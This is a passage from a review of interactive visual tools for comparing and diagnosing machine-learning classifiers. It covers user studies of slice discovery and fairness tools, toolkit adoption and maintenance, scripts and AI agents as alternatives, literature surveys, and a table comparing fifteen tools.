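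Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real benefit. It would have needed about 190 descriptions per method for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, but it had only about 45. PlaneSpot used an inner layer of the network being examined, so it was not strictly black-box in this study.

The percentages depend on how the researchers gathered the photographs. They used CLIP, which also supplied Domino's embeddings, to rank images by similarity to a description and then checked the top ones by hand. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical pictures. The network recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's 100 best matches for "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all the broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried three versions of the check:

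| Photographs that fit the description | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's best matches | CLIP's best matches for the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| CLIP's best matches | All photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Images that match the description better than the object's name | All photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The methods rank in the same order in all three versions, with Domino ahead of random errors. The share of people's conclusions that were right is much less certain, and for Domino it could be about half or almost nine tenths.

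Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, against 61% for all the algorithms' slices, and the correlation between fit and correctness was 0.06. These results count against an assumption often made in earlier evaluations, that a slice is useful if its images clearly have something in common.

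The way these algorithms work probably explains this. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes next to zebras, and the network finds the giraffe in 170 of them, about its usual rate. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may collect 20 of the 30 misses into a slice. The user then sees 20 errors that all include zebras and none of the 170 successes, and can easily conclude, wrongly, that the network fails when zebras are present.

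People also read the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Differing descriptions may all be correct, since a network can have several weaknesses that show up in the same pictures. But a team that relies on one person's description may miss the other weaknesses.

The study had no comparison group that guessed without seeing any errors. People in such a group might guess that a network misses objects that are small or partly hidden, and would often be right, so it is unclear how much of the 35% came from looking at the random errors.

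Participants could not test their ideas, and some said they would have liked to see more images to check their descriptions. VibE's search function meets this need; an engineer used it to check whether a detector really failed on fruit in markets. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) responds to Johnson and colleagues' finding with a tool that tries to collect all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right. The tool's developers see it as a complement to slice discovery, which suggests hypotheses that the tool can test.

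Other evaluations of slice-finding tools still measure users' opinions. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared a new tool with its predecessor on bear photographs. All four preferred the new one on every criterion, including how coherent the slices were and whether the slices matched the failures they expected. Given Johnson and colleagues' results, neither judgement can replace a check on fresh images.

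### Finding a disadvantaged group without understanding the measures

Most participants in these studies had technical training, but Verheyden and colleagues tested their fairness tool, FairAware, with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers recruited online. The tool shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to candidates. The 10,000 candidates were invented, and the researchers had built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency.

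After a tutorial, participants took a test on how the tool and its four fairness measures work, used the tool for about 17 minutes, and took the same test again. Six of the nine questions required written answers, which made guessing harder.

One task was to choose an attribute, such as gender or age, and name the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) got this right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "female". Some or all of those who gave unclear answers may have found the right group, which would raise the share to as much as 80%. But 60% is not a high score, because someone who chose gender and guessed the group would be right half the time.

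The test results were poor. The median score rose from 39.6% before using FairAware to 43.2% afterwards. This gain understates what people learned in the whole session, because they took the first test after the tutorial. Even this small gain may not be due to the tool, since people often do better the second time they take a test, and no control group repeated the test without using FairAware.

People who did well on the test were no more likely to name the right group. Verheyden and colleagues found that only time spent on the task significantly predicted success, although successful participants were also somewhat younger. Since the tool displays a score for each group, users can find the lowest-scoring group without knowing what the score means. They would need to know what it means to decide how much weight to give each measure, which the tool also lets them do.

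Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Their perceived understanding correlated more strongly with prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with final test scores (0.26). It was lower among those who found the work demanding (−0.43), but they did not score significantly worse. An interface that feels easy may therefore make people more confident without making them better informed. Opinions about single features were also unreliable. Seven people named the graph of relationships between attributes as the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for its intended task. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quiz questions into such tools to reveal misunderstandings before people make decisions.

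### Reading compared with inference

The studies differ too much to rank by their percentages, but they can be organized by what participants had to do.

| Study | Task | Alternative | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Assess a classifier's performance | Confusion matrix | More with the tool |
| *MLMC* | Answer questions about five classifiers | Spreadsheet of confusion matrices | 97% with the tool, 63% without |
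| Panavas and colleagues | Find shared and separate detections and describe errors | FiftyOne | 87.5% with the tool, 65% without |
| Johnson and colleagues | Say where a model will fail | Random errors | 73% and 49% with the algorithms, 35% without |
| Verheyden and colleagues | Name the most disadvantaged group | None | 60% with the tool |

The evidence that these tools make reading faster and more accurate comes from several tools, each of which did better than an alternative. The samples were small, but that matters less when the effect is as large as MLMC's eightfold gain in speed. The main weakness is the choice of alternatives, since a good table or a short script might have closed much of the gap.

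The evidence that these tools help people reach correct conclusions comes mainly from Johnson and colleagues, because they checked participants' conclusions against the model's behaviour on a further sample of images. One algorithm clearly helped, but the other may not have helped at all, and more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew with the better one were false by the main check. Data scientists who thought aloud while using Divisi quickly found plausible groups of errors, but this doesn't show that the groups were correct, since many of Johnson and colleagues' participants did the same and their descriptions turned out to be wrong.

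The two kinds of task also need different precautions. A second person who repeats the steps will find a misreading, such as the mistaken query in SetMLVis. A false inference can go unnoticed however often people recheck the same slice, because the slice doesn't contain the images that would refute it.

Three of the studies used students, who spent at most about two hours with data that the researchers had chosen. Experienced practitioners who know their data might draw better conclusions, or might see what they expect to see. Longer use could also help, since some participants in the SetMLVis study worked out the confusing query buttons only after experimenting with them for a while.

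### How the display affects which model people choose

Reading and inference matter because people then choose a model, and that choice may depend on how a tool presents the results. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) studied this in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* with more than 1,500 people, far more than any sample size given above.

In the main experiment, 1,326 participants repeatedly chose which of two models should invest their money or a client's. One model gave men and women the same return, and the other had a higher average return but favoured one sex. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everybody, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Some participants saw these figures as text and others as a bar chart.

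People who read the numbers as text chose the fair model more often than those who saw the same numbers as bars. Gaba and colleagues had predicted this because they thought written numbers make it easier to work out the difference between two values, while bars draw attention to the largest ones. Changing the colour or direction of the bars made little difference. People also accepted more bias when investing for themselves than for a client, and women chose the fair model more often than men did.

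None of these choices is right or wrong in itself. A woman who wants the highest return for herself has good reason to pick a model that pays women 80%. So the experiment measures what people value and notice, not whether they understood the data. It also used two simple models instead of an interactive tool.

An experiment by Gaba and colleagues comes closer to testing for mistakes. They told participants that one of two models was biased, whether or not this was true. Participants then chose that model less often, even when it was the fairer one according to the figures they were shown. In that case, anyone who avoided it for the sake of fairness ended up with the less fair model. Tools that automatically flag suspicious groups or models could have the same effect when the flag is a false alarm.

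## Observations of the tools in use

In the controlled studies, researchers chose the tool, the data and the tasks. At work, people decide for themselves whether a tool is worth setting up, and their questions are about models they are responsible for. The evidence on use at work comes from the tools' makers, interviews with practitioners and the public records of open-source projects. Most of it concerns fairness toolkits, many of which are code libraries with few interactive charts, so it applies only partly to tools such as Boxer.

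### What people did with the What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues describe three uses of their tool on real problems. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected a production model that predicted a number rather than a label. The researcher loaded 2,000 test instances, edited some by hand and then looked at the partial dependence plots. A feature that should have mattered a good deal had a flat plot for every instance the researcher tried. The plot was flat because a bug in the surrounding software kept the feature from reaching the model in service, though a flat plot can also mean that a model has learned to ignore a feature. Nobody had noticed the bug for some time, and the researcher fixed it.

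In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's next health measurement from an earlier one. The first version almost always gave higher predictions than the second. The engineer plotted the true outcomes against the earlier measurements and saw that in the first version's training data, the outcome was nearly always the higher of the two. The code that prepared those data had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model was, in the engineer's words, "just solving a different problem". The engineer could not have found the mistake from error figures, because the same code had prepared the test data.

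Both discoveries could have been made without the What-If Tool. The same bug would have shown up if someone had shuffled the first model's feature and seen that the model's error didn't change, and any charting program could have drawn the engineer's plot. But somebody has to think of making such a check, and people may be more likely to do so when it takes only a few clicks.

The third case is the only one about a classifier. A group of MIT students used more than 150,000 records of police stops in Boston from 2011 to 2015 to train a linear classifier that predicted whether officers searched or frisked the person. The nearest counterfactual to a stop often differed from it only in the officer and the time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, gender or race, which they had not expected. The matches suggest that a change of officer was often enough to flip a prediction,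 but they are weaker evidence that the officer had the largest effect, because the tool's distance formula makes such matches more likely.

The students also compared racial groups by equal opportunity. They concluded that white people had the most advantage, while Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one. This result is hard to interpret because the classifier imitates the police. Its recall is the share of actual searches that it reproduces, so unequal recall means that it reproduces officers' searches more often for some groups than for others. Recall doesn't show whether the officers had good reason to search anyone. The records also leave out everyone the police did not stop.

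Wexler and all five co-authors worked at Google and had an interest in the tool's success. The two bug reports are still fairly credible, since a programmer can confirm that sort of fault by reading the code. During 15 months of development, the researchers studied four teams and eight individuals at Google, who tried an early version on their own models and used it in their daily work for two to three weeks. They also held a workshop for five beginners and another, at Harvard, for more than 70 people. The paper reports three successes but not how many people found nothing useful or gave up, so it doesn't show how often such discoveries happen.

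The developers' reports of design problems are easier to trust because they had less reason to exaggerate them. They had hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so its users were people with some experience of machine learning. Many were seeing partial dependence plots and counterfactuals for the first time. In one view, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the points. Users found this confusing, although designers usually consider immediate updates good practice, and the team replaced the points with confusion matrices and performance curves.

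### Why practitioners use or reject fairness toolkits

Participants in Google's internal study had the developers' help in setting up the tool, but people who start alone face more obstacles. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits, including the What-If Tool, with the needs that practitioners described in a focus group, an interview and a survey. They found compatibility problems, poor integration with other software, and inadequate documentation and support. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), which summarises this research, adds that the practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn.

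In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues asked 20 practitioners to make decisions with fairness toolkits in a simulated scenario. They concluded that the toolkits needed to be easier to use and to fit better into people's existing work. Deng and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners, who thought aloud as they used toolkits, and found that beginners had particular difficulty. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) evaluated tools for testing whether software is fair. Some cost little and ran in several programming environments, but many were hard to use and lacked detailed instructions.

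A toolkit can also be too easy to use. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners as they planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Twenty already knew one of two code libraries, Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten planned the model without a toolkit, received a tutorial on one of the libraries and then planned a second model to predict how much people would use medical services.

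After the tutorial, the newcomers began to discuss whether their model's outputs might be unfair and how to weigh fairness against accuracy, which they had not done on their own before. But 6 of the 10 newcomers used the toolkit uncritically, as did 4 of the 9 people with moderate experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. They calculated every measure it offered without asking which ones suited the problem, and accepted the model if the numbers passed some limit, often an arbitrary one. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the least and most experienced about 8% of the time. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

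The newcomers' improvement may not have come from the toolkit. Between the two tasks they also answered questions about possible harms, and one of them credited the discussion more than the software. Contact with other people seems to have mattered for experienced users too. All ten participants who had dealt more with researchers or mixed teams chose fairness measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned about the measures mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. Similarly, FairAware's users could name the most disadvantaged group without understanding the measures on the screen.

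Practitioners in the study said they chose a toolkit for its compatibility, frequent maintenance, ease of learning and documentation. These reasons don't reliably show which toolkit is better, since some practitioners chose Fairlearn and others chose AIF360, both because the toolkit was compatible with their existing code. Often they knew only one of the two.

Employers also influence whether people do this work. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants said that an organisation has to value the work enough to give people time for it. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) examined such pressures through interviews and workshops on measuring performance separately for each demographic group, with 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies. In *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), habit was associated with practitioners' intention to use fairness toolkits and with their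 actual use of them. That is almost true by definition, because people form a habit by using something, and it doesn't explain how they start.

### What public code shows

People may describe their work as more careful than it is, so Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, searched the code-sharing website GitHub for projects that use any of seven fairness toolkits. In March 2025 they found 1,096 candidates. About half were copies of research experiments or teaching material, and only 31 seemed to apply machine learning to a practical problem. After they removed duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation, 20 remained.

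The latest versions of these 20 projects called the toolkits 106 times. Of these calls, 99 measured or displayed unfairness and only 7 tried to reduce it. Cannavale and colleagues suggest that developers avoided functions that reduce unfairness because these change the model and may make it less accurate. They also found that developers usually added measurements early and then left them unchanged.

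Even a count of 20 projects may overstate practical use, because several were probably coursework. Eight began between September and November 2024 and ended between 9 and 17 December, and two of those eight have what looks like a university course code in their names. The reported median lifetime of measurement code, about 620 days, can't be typical of these projects, because only one of the 20 has a history that long.

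The search shows that fairness toolkits are rare in public applied projects, but it can't show how often people use interactive tools. Cannavale and colleagues left out the What-If Tool because developers mostly operate it on the screen instead of calling it from their code. Comparing two models in Boxer leaves no record on GitHub either. The search also doesn't cover companies' private code.

### How long the software lasts

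Someone who adopts a tool also depends on its developers to maintain it. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 fairness projects on GitHub. They classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived (closed to changes by their owners), though these percentages match a total of 59 projects (19, 37 and 3) rather than 61. They also reported that 53% of projects became inactive within three years.

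The researchers used a random forest, trained on 1,003 other projects with known status, to classify each project as active or inactive. "Active" was meant to describe a project whose code had changed in the previous six months, and "inactive" usually one with little activity for two years, so projects between the two are hard to place. An inactive project may also be finished, since a small program that calculates a fairness measure might need no changes for years.

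Active projects had on average about 14 more contributors than inactive ones, and more reported issues and accepted code changes. This does not show that recruiting contributors keeps a project active, because healthy projects attract contributors. The comparison is also circular, since the random forest used the number of contributors, issues and changes to decide which projects were active.

A project's origin is more informative because it was not among the features listed for the random forest. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations had the steadiest activity. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for example, had 637 accepted sets of code changes in 2022. Activity in most university and individual projects was lower and more sporadic. FairSight, the ranking tool, was an exception among academic projects, with low but consistent activity from 2019 to 2024.

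Boxer, FairVis and Divisi also came from university researchers, who have less reason to maintain a tool once they have published the paper about it. Even with a large company's support, the What-If Tool has had no release since October 2021, and interest in it on GitHub declined after a burst.

Without maintenance, query tools probably break sooner than stored-results tools. A query tool must communicate with the software that runs the model, and that software keeps changing. A stored-results tool needs only a file of labels and predictions, which any classifier can still produce. Both can break when browsers or the libraries they depend on change.

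### Scripts as the usual alternative

The developers of MLMC wanted to test it against a similar interactive program but decided that none "seems widespread enough". *MLMC* says that summary measures and confusion matrices are still the preferred methods. This is an impression rather than a count, and it doesn't apply to all visual software, since FiftyOne is widely used for images. But it fits the experience of the two experts who helped with the design, one working on classifying scientific papers and the other on bird sounds. Both relied on overall measures such as accuracy. They knew these were not enough, but working out measures for each label by hand took much more effort.

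In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight commercial programs that build models automatically, four with a graphical interface and four that users control through code. Very few had dashboards that compared fairness measures across groups. Users of the code-based programs often had to write the comparison themselves or find another library for it.

Writing it is not difficult. Take the imaginary classifiers A and B, each wrong on 100 of 1,000 instances. If a table called "data" holds the correct labels, both sets of predictions and each person's age group, two lines of Python show where A fails and B does not:

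```
only_a = data[(data.a != data.truth) & (data.b == data.truth)]
only_a.groupby("age_group").size()
```

The first line selects the 60 instances that only A gets wrong, and the second counts them by age group. A developer can save the script, run it on every new version of A and send it to a colleague, who can see exactly which instances it selected. Scripts can also handle more data. The What-If Tool holds all its data in the computer's memory, and in 2019 Wexler and colleagues estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of simple data or 2,000 small images.

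Scripts are slower for exploration. If the count by age shows nothing, the developer has to write another line for income, another for region, and more code to draw a chart or open individual records. Wexler and colleagues found that their intended users typically relied on "cumbersome model-specific code", and built the What-If Tool so that people could test many ideas without writing code. A visual tool may also show a pattern the user had not thought to look for, as the flat plot did.

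Speed is a weaker argument for dedicated tools now that AI agents can write and run scripts to compare classifiers from a request in plain language. People can ask follow-up questions the same way, and they can still save and check the code. The controlled studies of Squares, MLMC and SetMLVis compared the tools with a confusion matrix, a spreadsheet and FiftyOne, so they don't show whether a dedicated tool would still be faster or more accurate than using an agent.

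Agents make it more important to check the results, because a script can run without an error message and still be wrong. Suppose an agent correctly marks the errors of A and B in two separate files, but the files list the instances in different orders and the script matches them row by row. Both accuracies remain 90%, but the number of shared errors falls from 40 to about 10 because the script pairs A's results with B's at random. The wrong number looks reasonable because independent errors would produce it too. A user who opened a few of the supposed shared errors and compared both predictions with the original records would soon notice the problem.

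An agent can also test hundreds of subsets in seconds and report only the most striking results, which may be due to chance. Users can ask it to record every test and to confirm its findings on new data.

Finding other faults requires knowledge of the subject. An agent that only calculated the health model's errors would have found nothing wrong. The engineer noticed the swapped measurements because the outcomes were nearly always higher than the earlier values, which the engineer did not expect. An agent that read the data-preparation code might have found the bug sooner.

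Checks like these don't require as many views as Boxer has. A list of instances and two or three linked charts may be enough, and an agent can produce those too. But a chart an agent has just programmed may contain the same kind of mistake as its analysis. An established tool draws charts with code that many people have already used, so the user can concentrate on whether the finding is true.

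## Literature surveys: which tasks are covered and which are neglected

Someone looking for an established tool can start with several surveys, each covering dozens or hundreds of papers on visual tools for machine learning. They show where researchers have put their effort, but it is harder to tell from them which tools compare black-box classifiers, because the surveys group the papers for other purposes.

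### How the surveys selected and sorted papers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, selected 259 papers, mostly from eight visualisation conferences and journals over the previous ten years. Three doctoral students checked the titles, then the abstracts, and read the full text if they were still unsure. They grouped the papers by the stage at which a tool helps:

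| Stage | Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before building a model | Improve data and labels | 31 |
| | Improve features | 6 |
| While building it | Understand the model | 30 |
| | Diagnose training problems | 19 |
| | Steer the model | 29 |
| After building it | Understand results for static data | 43 |
| | Understand results for data that change over time | 101 |

More than half the papers are in the last stage, where tools mostly present a model's output to its users. The first group includes DataDebugger and a tool by Bäuerle and colleagues, which both help people find wrong labels. There is no group for comparing models, so a tool like Boxer could reasonably go under understanding, diagnosis or results.

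Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a survey first published in 2020, searched for papers that paired a word related to trust, such as "bias" or "error", with one related to machine learning. They also followed up references. At least two of them reviewed each of 70 doubtful papers, and a third decided when the two disagreed. They ended up with 200 papers and 119 categories, and a paper could belong to many categories. One person coded 75% of the papers, which helps consistency, but that person's misreadings could affect most of the data.

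Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2023), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, extended the collection to 542 techniques by September 2023. Subtracting the old counts from the new ones shows how the 342 additions differ, provided the original papers kept their codes:

| Category | First 200 | 342 added later |
|---|---|---|
| Treats models as black boxes | 144 (72.0%) | 251 (73.4%) |
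| Compares algorithms | 61 (30.5%) | 53 (15.5%) |
| Lets users test what-if questions | 40 (20.0%) | 47 (13.7%) |
| Deals with fairness | 6 (3.0%) | 23 (6.7%) |
| Handles several labels per instance | 9 (4.5%) | 12 (3.5%) |
| Not evaluated with users | 102 (51.0%) | 94 (27.5%) |

Comparison became a much smaller share of new work, although the number of papers per year did not fall. Evaluation with users became more common, but this includes interviews and informal feedback. Only 27 of the 542 techniques were evaluated against another tool. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues say this is because most techniques have no suitable counterpart.

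Two surveys from 2026 cover only the IEEE VIS conference and its predecessor. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) covers 184 papers, selected from 255 in relevant conference sessions between 2016 and 2025. Two people independently coded 41 papers and agreed on 94% of the codes. Classification was the most common task, at 43.5% of papers.

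Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used language models for much of their survey, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*. They narrowed 1,052 papers to 514 by keyword and kept those that two language models both classified as relevant. A further check for relevant figures left 128 papers. Of these, 93.8% showed a model's outputs and 69.5% evaluated its performance. The percentages are approximate, because the automatic coding made a fair number of errors when Wu and colleagues tested it on papers they had coded by hand. The coding also covered no more than three figures per paper, so it could miss a comparison view shown in a fourth.

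### Why the categories don't identify comparison tools

A tool for comparing black-box classifiers must meet several conditions at once, but the published totals mostly cover one condition at a time. In the 2023 collection, 395 techniques treat models as black boxes, 288 deal with supervised classification and 114 compare algorithms. Based on these totals, anywhere from 0 to 114 techniques could do all three. Combining filters on the collection's website would narrow this range, but the definitions would still be a problem.

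Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use "algorithm" for a method, such as a random forest, and "model" for what it produces after training. Their "comparison" category is for tools that compare different algorithms. Tools that compare snapshots of one model belong under "in situ comparison", and a tool that compares models by their scores could fall under "performance". Someone comparing two versions of a neural network would therefore have to search all three categories. The black-box category includes ATMSeer, which lets users steer an automatic search for new models, so that category covers more than tools for examining the predictions of finished ones.

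Xing and colleagues put model comparison in the same category as error inspection and performance analysis. Their survey also leaves out Boxer, which appeared at EuroVis, a different conference. Other reviews are narrower. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) classifies 26 visualisations that explain single predictions, drawn from 20 publicly available tools.

None of these categories shows whether a tool improves anyone's work. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) looked for such evidence in 52 papers, including those on Boxer, the What-If Tool and DataDebugger. The sample came from Yuan and colleagues' list, with newer papers added. All 52 relied on case studies, and only 8 measured how well users performed. Nineteen described or measured the effect of changing a model or its data after using the tool. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a successful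 case proves only that a tool can help once. The sample leaves out papers that focus on trust and fairness, so these figures may not apply to tools such as FairVis.

### Fifteen tools compared

The table below covers interactive tools from earlier sections that can work without access to a classifier's internals, except those that must train new models or need a causal graph. "Stored" means the tool needs only existing predictions. The number of models is the largest number compared in one display or analysis in the tool's published examples. Evidence is ranked from strongest to weakest: controlled comparisons with another method, results checked against unseen data or known errors, discoveries in real projects, and trials or worked cases without such checks. The selection is meant to include every main goal, so the table's counts don't show how common each kind of tool is in the field.

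| Tool | Main goal | Stored results or queries | Models at once | Type of label | Strongest evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleMatrix | Combine classifiers | Stored | 8 | One of many | Five users' combinations did well on unseen images |
| Squares | Assess performance | Stored | 1 | One of several | Controlled comparison with a confusion matrix |
| Manifold | Find where models differ | Stored | 2 per chart | One of several, or a number | Worked case with a better retrained model |
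| ML-ModelExplorer | Choose a model | Stored | 10 | One of several | Worked case |
| Boxer | Compare classifiers on subsets | Stored | About 12 | One of several | Worked case with a better retrained classifier |
| VAR | Choose among near-equal models | Stored | 152 | Any, if each model has an overall score | Comments from five experts |
| MLMC | Compare performance on each label | Stored | 5 | Several per instance | Controlled comparison with a spreadsheet |
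| SetMLVis | Find shared and separate detections | Stored | 4 | Labelled rectangles in images | Controlled comparison with FiftyOne |
| FairVis | Check fairness | Stored | 1 | One of two | Worked cases |
| Bäuerle and colleagues' tool | Find wrong labels | Stored | 1 | One of several | Ten users removed most of the planted errors |
| Divisi | Search for subsets with many errors | Stored | 1 | Any, if predictions are right or wrong | Trial with 13 data scientists |
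| VibE | Explain errors on images | Stored | 1 | Any, if each image has a score | Engineer traced an apparent failure to inconsistent labels |
| Prospector | Test changes to inputs | Queries | 1 | One of two, with a score | Worked cases |
| What-If Tool | Test changes to inputs | Either | 2 | One of several, or a number | Users found two bugs in real projects |
| Language Interpretability Tool | Test changes to text | Queries | 2 | Several types | Worked cases |

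The three tools that can query a model show at most two models at once, while several tools that use stored results show many more. None of the three controlled comparisons tested whether people chose a better model or detected a model's sensitivity to a feature.

### Where the tools fall short

Only 21 of the 542 techniques handle data with several labels per instance, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues saw no sign of an increase. MLMC is the best choice in the table for such data. For questions it does not cover, a user can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem in Boxer and load the other true labels as features. This takes one analysis per label, so seven for data with seven labels. With sound recordings, it could show whether a classifier misses "child" mainly when a woman is also speaking.

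Boxer is suitable for comparing about a dozen classifiers, and VAR for hundreds. *MLMC* also mentions MyriadCues, which focuses on how models rank on different metrics and how stable those rankings are. With many models, it is difficult to show which ones share which errors. SetMLVis needs 15 bars for four models and would need 4,095 for twelve. Boxer's chart of how many classifiers got each instance right needs only 13 bars for twelve classifiers, but it doesn't show which classifiers were right.

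No tool in the table sends the same altered input to many models. A script can do this and save the predictions for Boxer, as Gleicher and colleagues did with the early modern plays, but each follow-up question requires running the script again.

**Missing or disputed ground truth.** If there are no correct labels, a user can load one classifier's predictions in their place, and the confusion matrix will then count disagreements between two classifiers. If several people have labelled the same items, LabelInspect, one of the tools Yuan and colleagues describe, helps experts find doubtful labels and unreliable labellers. LabelInspect is meant to improve the labels, so it helps little when competent people still disagree.

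In that case the ranking of classifiers may depend on whose labels they use. Suppose the imaginary classifiers A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 instances, and experts dispute 50 of the labels. By the current labels, A is right on 30 of these and B on 10. If there are only two possible labels and the experts who dispute the current ones are correct about all 50, A's total falls to 890 and B's rises to 930. Gleicher and colleagues' extension of Boxer draws a range of possible accuracies for predictions that a classifier leaves undecided. A similar range for undecided labels would be useful, but no tool in the table is known to draw one.

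**Uncertainty on small subsets.** The 2023 collection lists 84 techniques under "uncertainty awareness", but that category mainly covers data that fit badly or are borderline. It does not identify tools that show how far a measured accuracy might be off. VibE is the closest in the table because it gives confidence intervals when users compare groups of images, but only for one model.

To compare two classifiers on a subset, a user needs to know how many instances each one alone gets wrong. Suppose that, of 20 people, A alone misclassifies 4 and B alone misclassifies 1. Their accuracies differ by 15 percentage points, but five coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 37.5% of the time. Boxer provides both counts but not this calculation, which a tool could easily do for every subset it displays.

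**Change over time.** The 101 papers on changing data in Yuan and colleagues' survey are about understanding results for such data, not following a classifier's accuracy from month to month. Only about 15 of the papers in Xing and colleagues' survey describe tools that save or manage successive versions of a model. The most relevant specialised tool in these surveys is ConceptExplorer (2020), cited by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, which analyses how patterns shift in time series from several sources. For ordinary classifiers, a user can load the month as a feature in Boxer and treat each version as a separate classifier.

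Changes in the population can also alter a comparison when neither classifier has changed. When 10% of people were under 25, A and B were both 90% accurate overall, although B did much better in that group. If the group's share rises to 30%, A's overall accuracy falls to 85.6% and B's rises to 91.1%. A chart of overall accuracy would make it look as if A had deteriorated, so a useful tool would also show the accuracy within each group and the group sizes.

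Divisi is the strongest candidate for very large data, since its developers tested it on 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features. Boxer becomes slow with tens of thousands of instances. A sample is usually enough to measure overall accuracy. If a classifier is 90% accurate on 10,000 instances drawn at random from 10 million, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points. But a group that makes up one instance in 1,000 would have about 10 members in the sample, compared with 10,000 in the full data. Developers can avoid this loss by calculating counts from the full data on a server and sending only those to the display. Large numbers of labels or features are harder to handle, because they take up space on the screen and give users more to search through.

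**Language models used as classifiers.** About a fifth of the papers in Xing and colleagues' survey involve language models or related networks, but many of the tools they describe are for writing text or understanding how a model works. The Language Interpretability Tool is the best fit in the table, since users can edit a text and compare two models' responses. Rewording a language model's instructions can change how it classifies, so each wording is in effect a new classifier. The tool doesn't fully solve this problem, and Xing and colleagues found that most systems offered almost no visual help in comparing prompts.

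Testing four models with five prompts each, three times, produces 60 sets of predictions, five times as many as Boxer was used with. Repeats are needed because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If 8% of answers change when nothing has been edited, a 10% change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit mattered. A tool that works from stored results can treat each repeat as a separate classifier, and answers that match none of the permitted labels can have their own label.

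### One general tool or several specialised ones

The workarounds above support the case for general tools. Boxer has no special functions for prompts, monthly results or pairs of disputed labels, but users can study any of these if they can put the information into a table. Its developers used it for films, mushrooms, old books and predictions of reoffending without adding a new chart for each. Users can also pursue several goals in the same tool. Someone choosing a model may notice that it fails on a particular group, check whether that group is treated unfairly and then find that some of the group's labels are wrong. With separate tools, they would have to learn each one and transfer the selected instances between them.

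This flexibility leaves more work to the user. Boxer doesn't suggest which of 50 features to examine, while Divisi searches through combinations of features. Tools with the same goal may also differ in depth. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how several features act together in individual predictions, which Prospector cannot do.

Controlled studies also favour specialised tools, though less clearly than they seem to. Squares, MLMC and SetMLVis each did better than an alternative, but none of the alternatives was a general comparison tool such as Boxer. The nearest thing to a direct test is an evaluation of FairSight, the tool for checking fairness in rankings, against the What-If Tool, which has many other uses. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues report that FairSight performed better. This supports using a specialised tool for fairness, but it doesn't show whether a person with five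 different tasks would do better with five tools.

A general tool is the better starting point for most comparisons of stored predictions, because the steps are the same and the user may not yet know what the problem is. A specialised tool is worth the extra effort when the user has to repeat the same task often, or when the task needs a calculation that the general tool can't do, such as searching thousands of feature combinations or matching rectangles in images. The two can share a file with one row per instance and one column of predictions per classifier, so a subset found by Divisi, for example, can become another column for Boxer to display.
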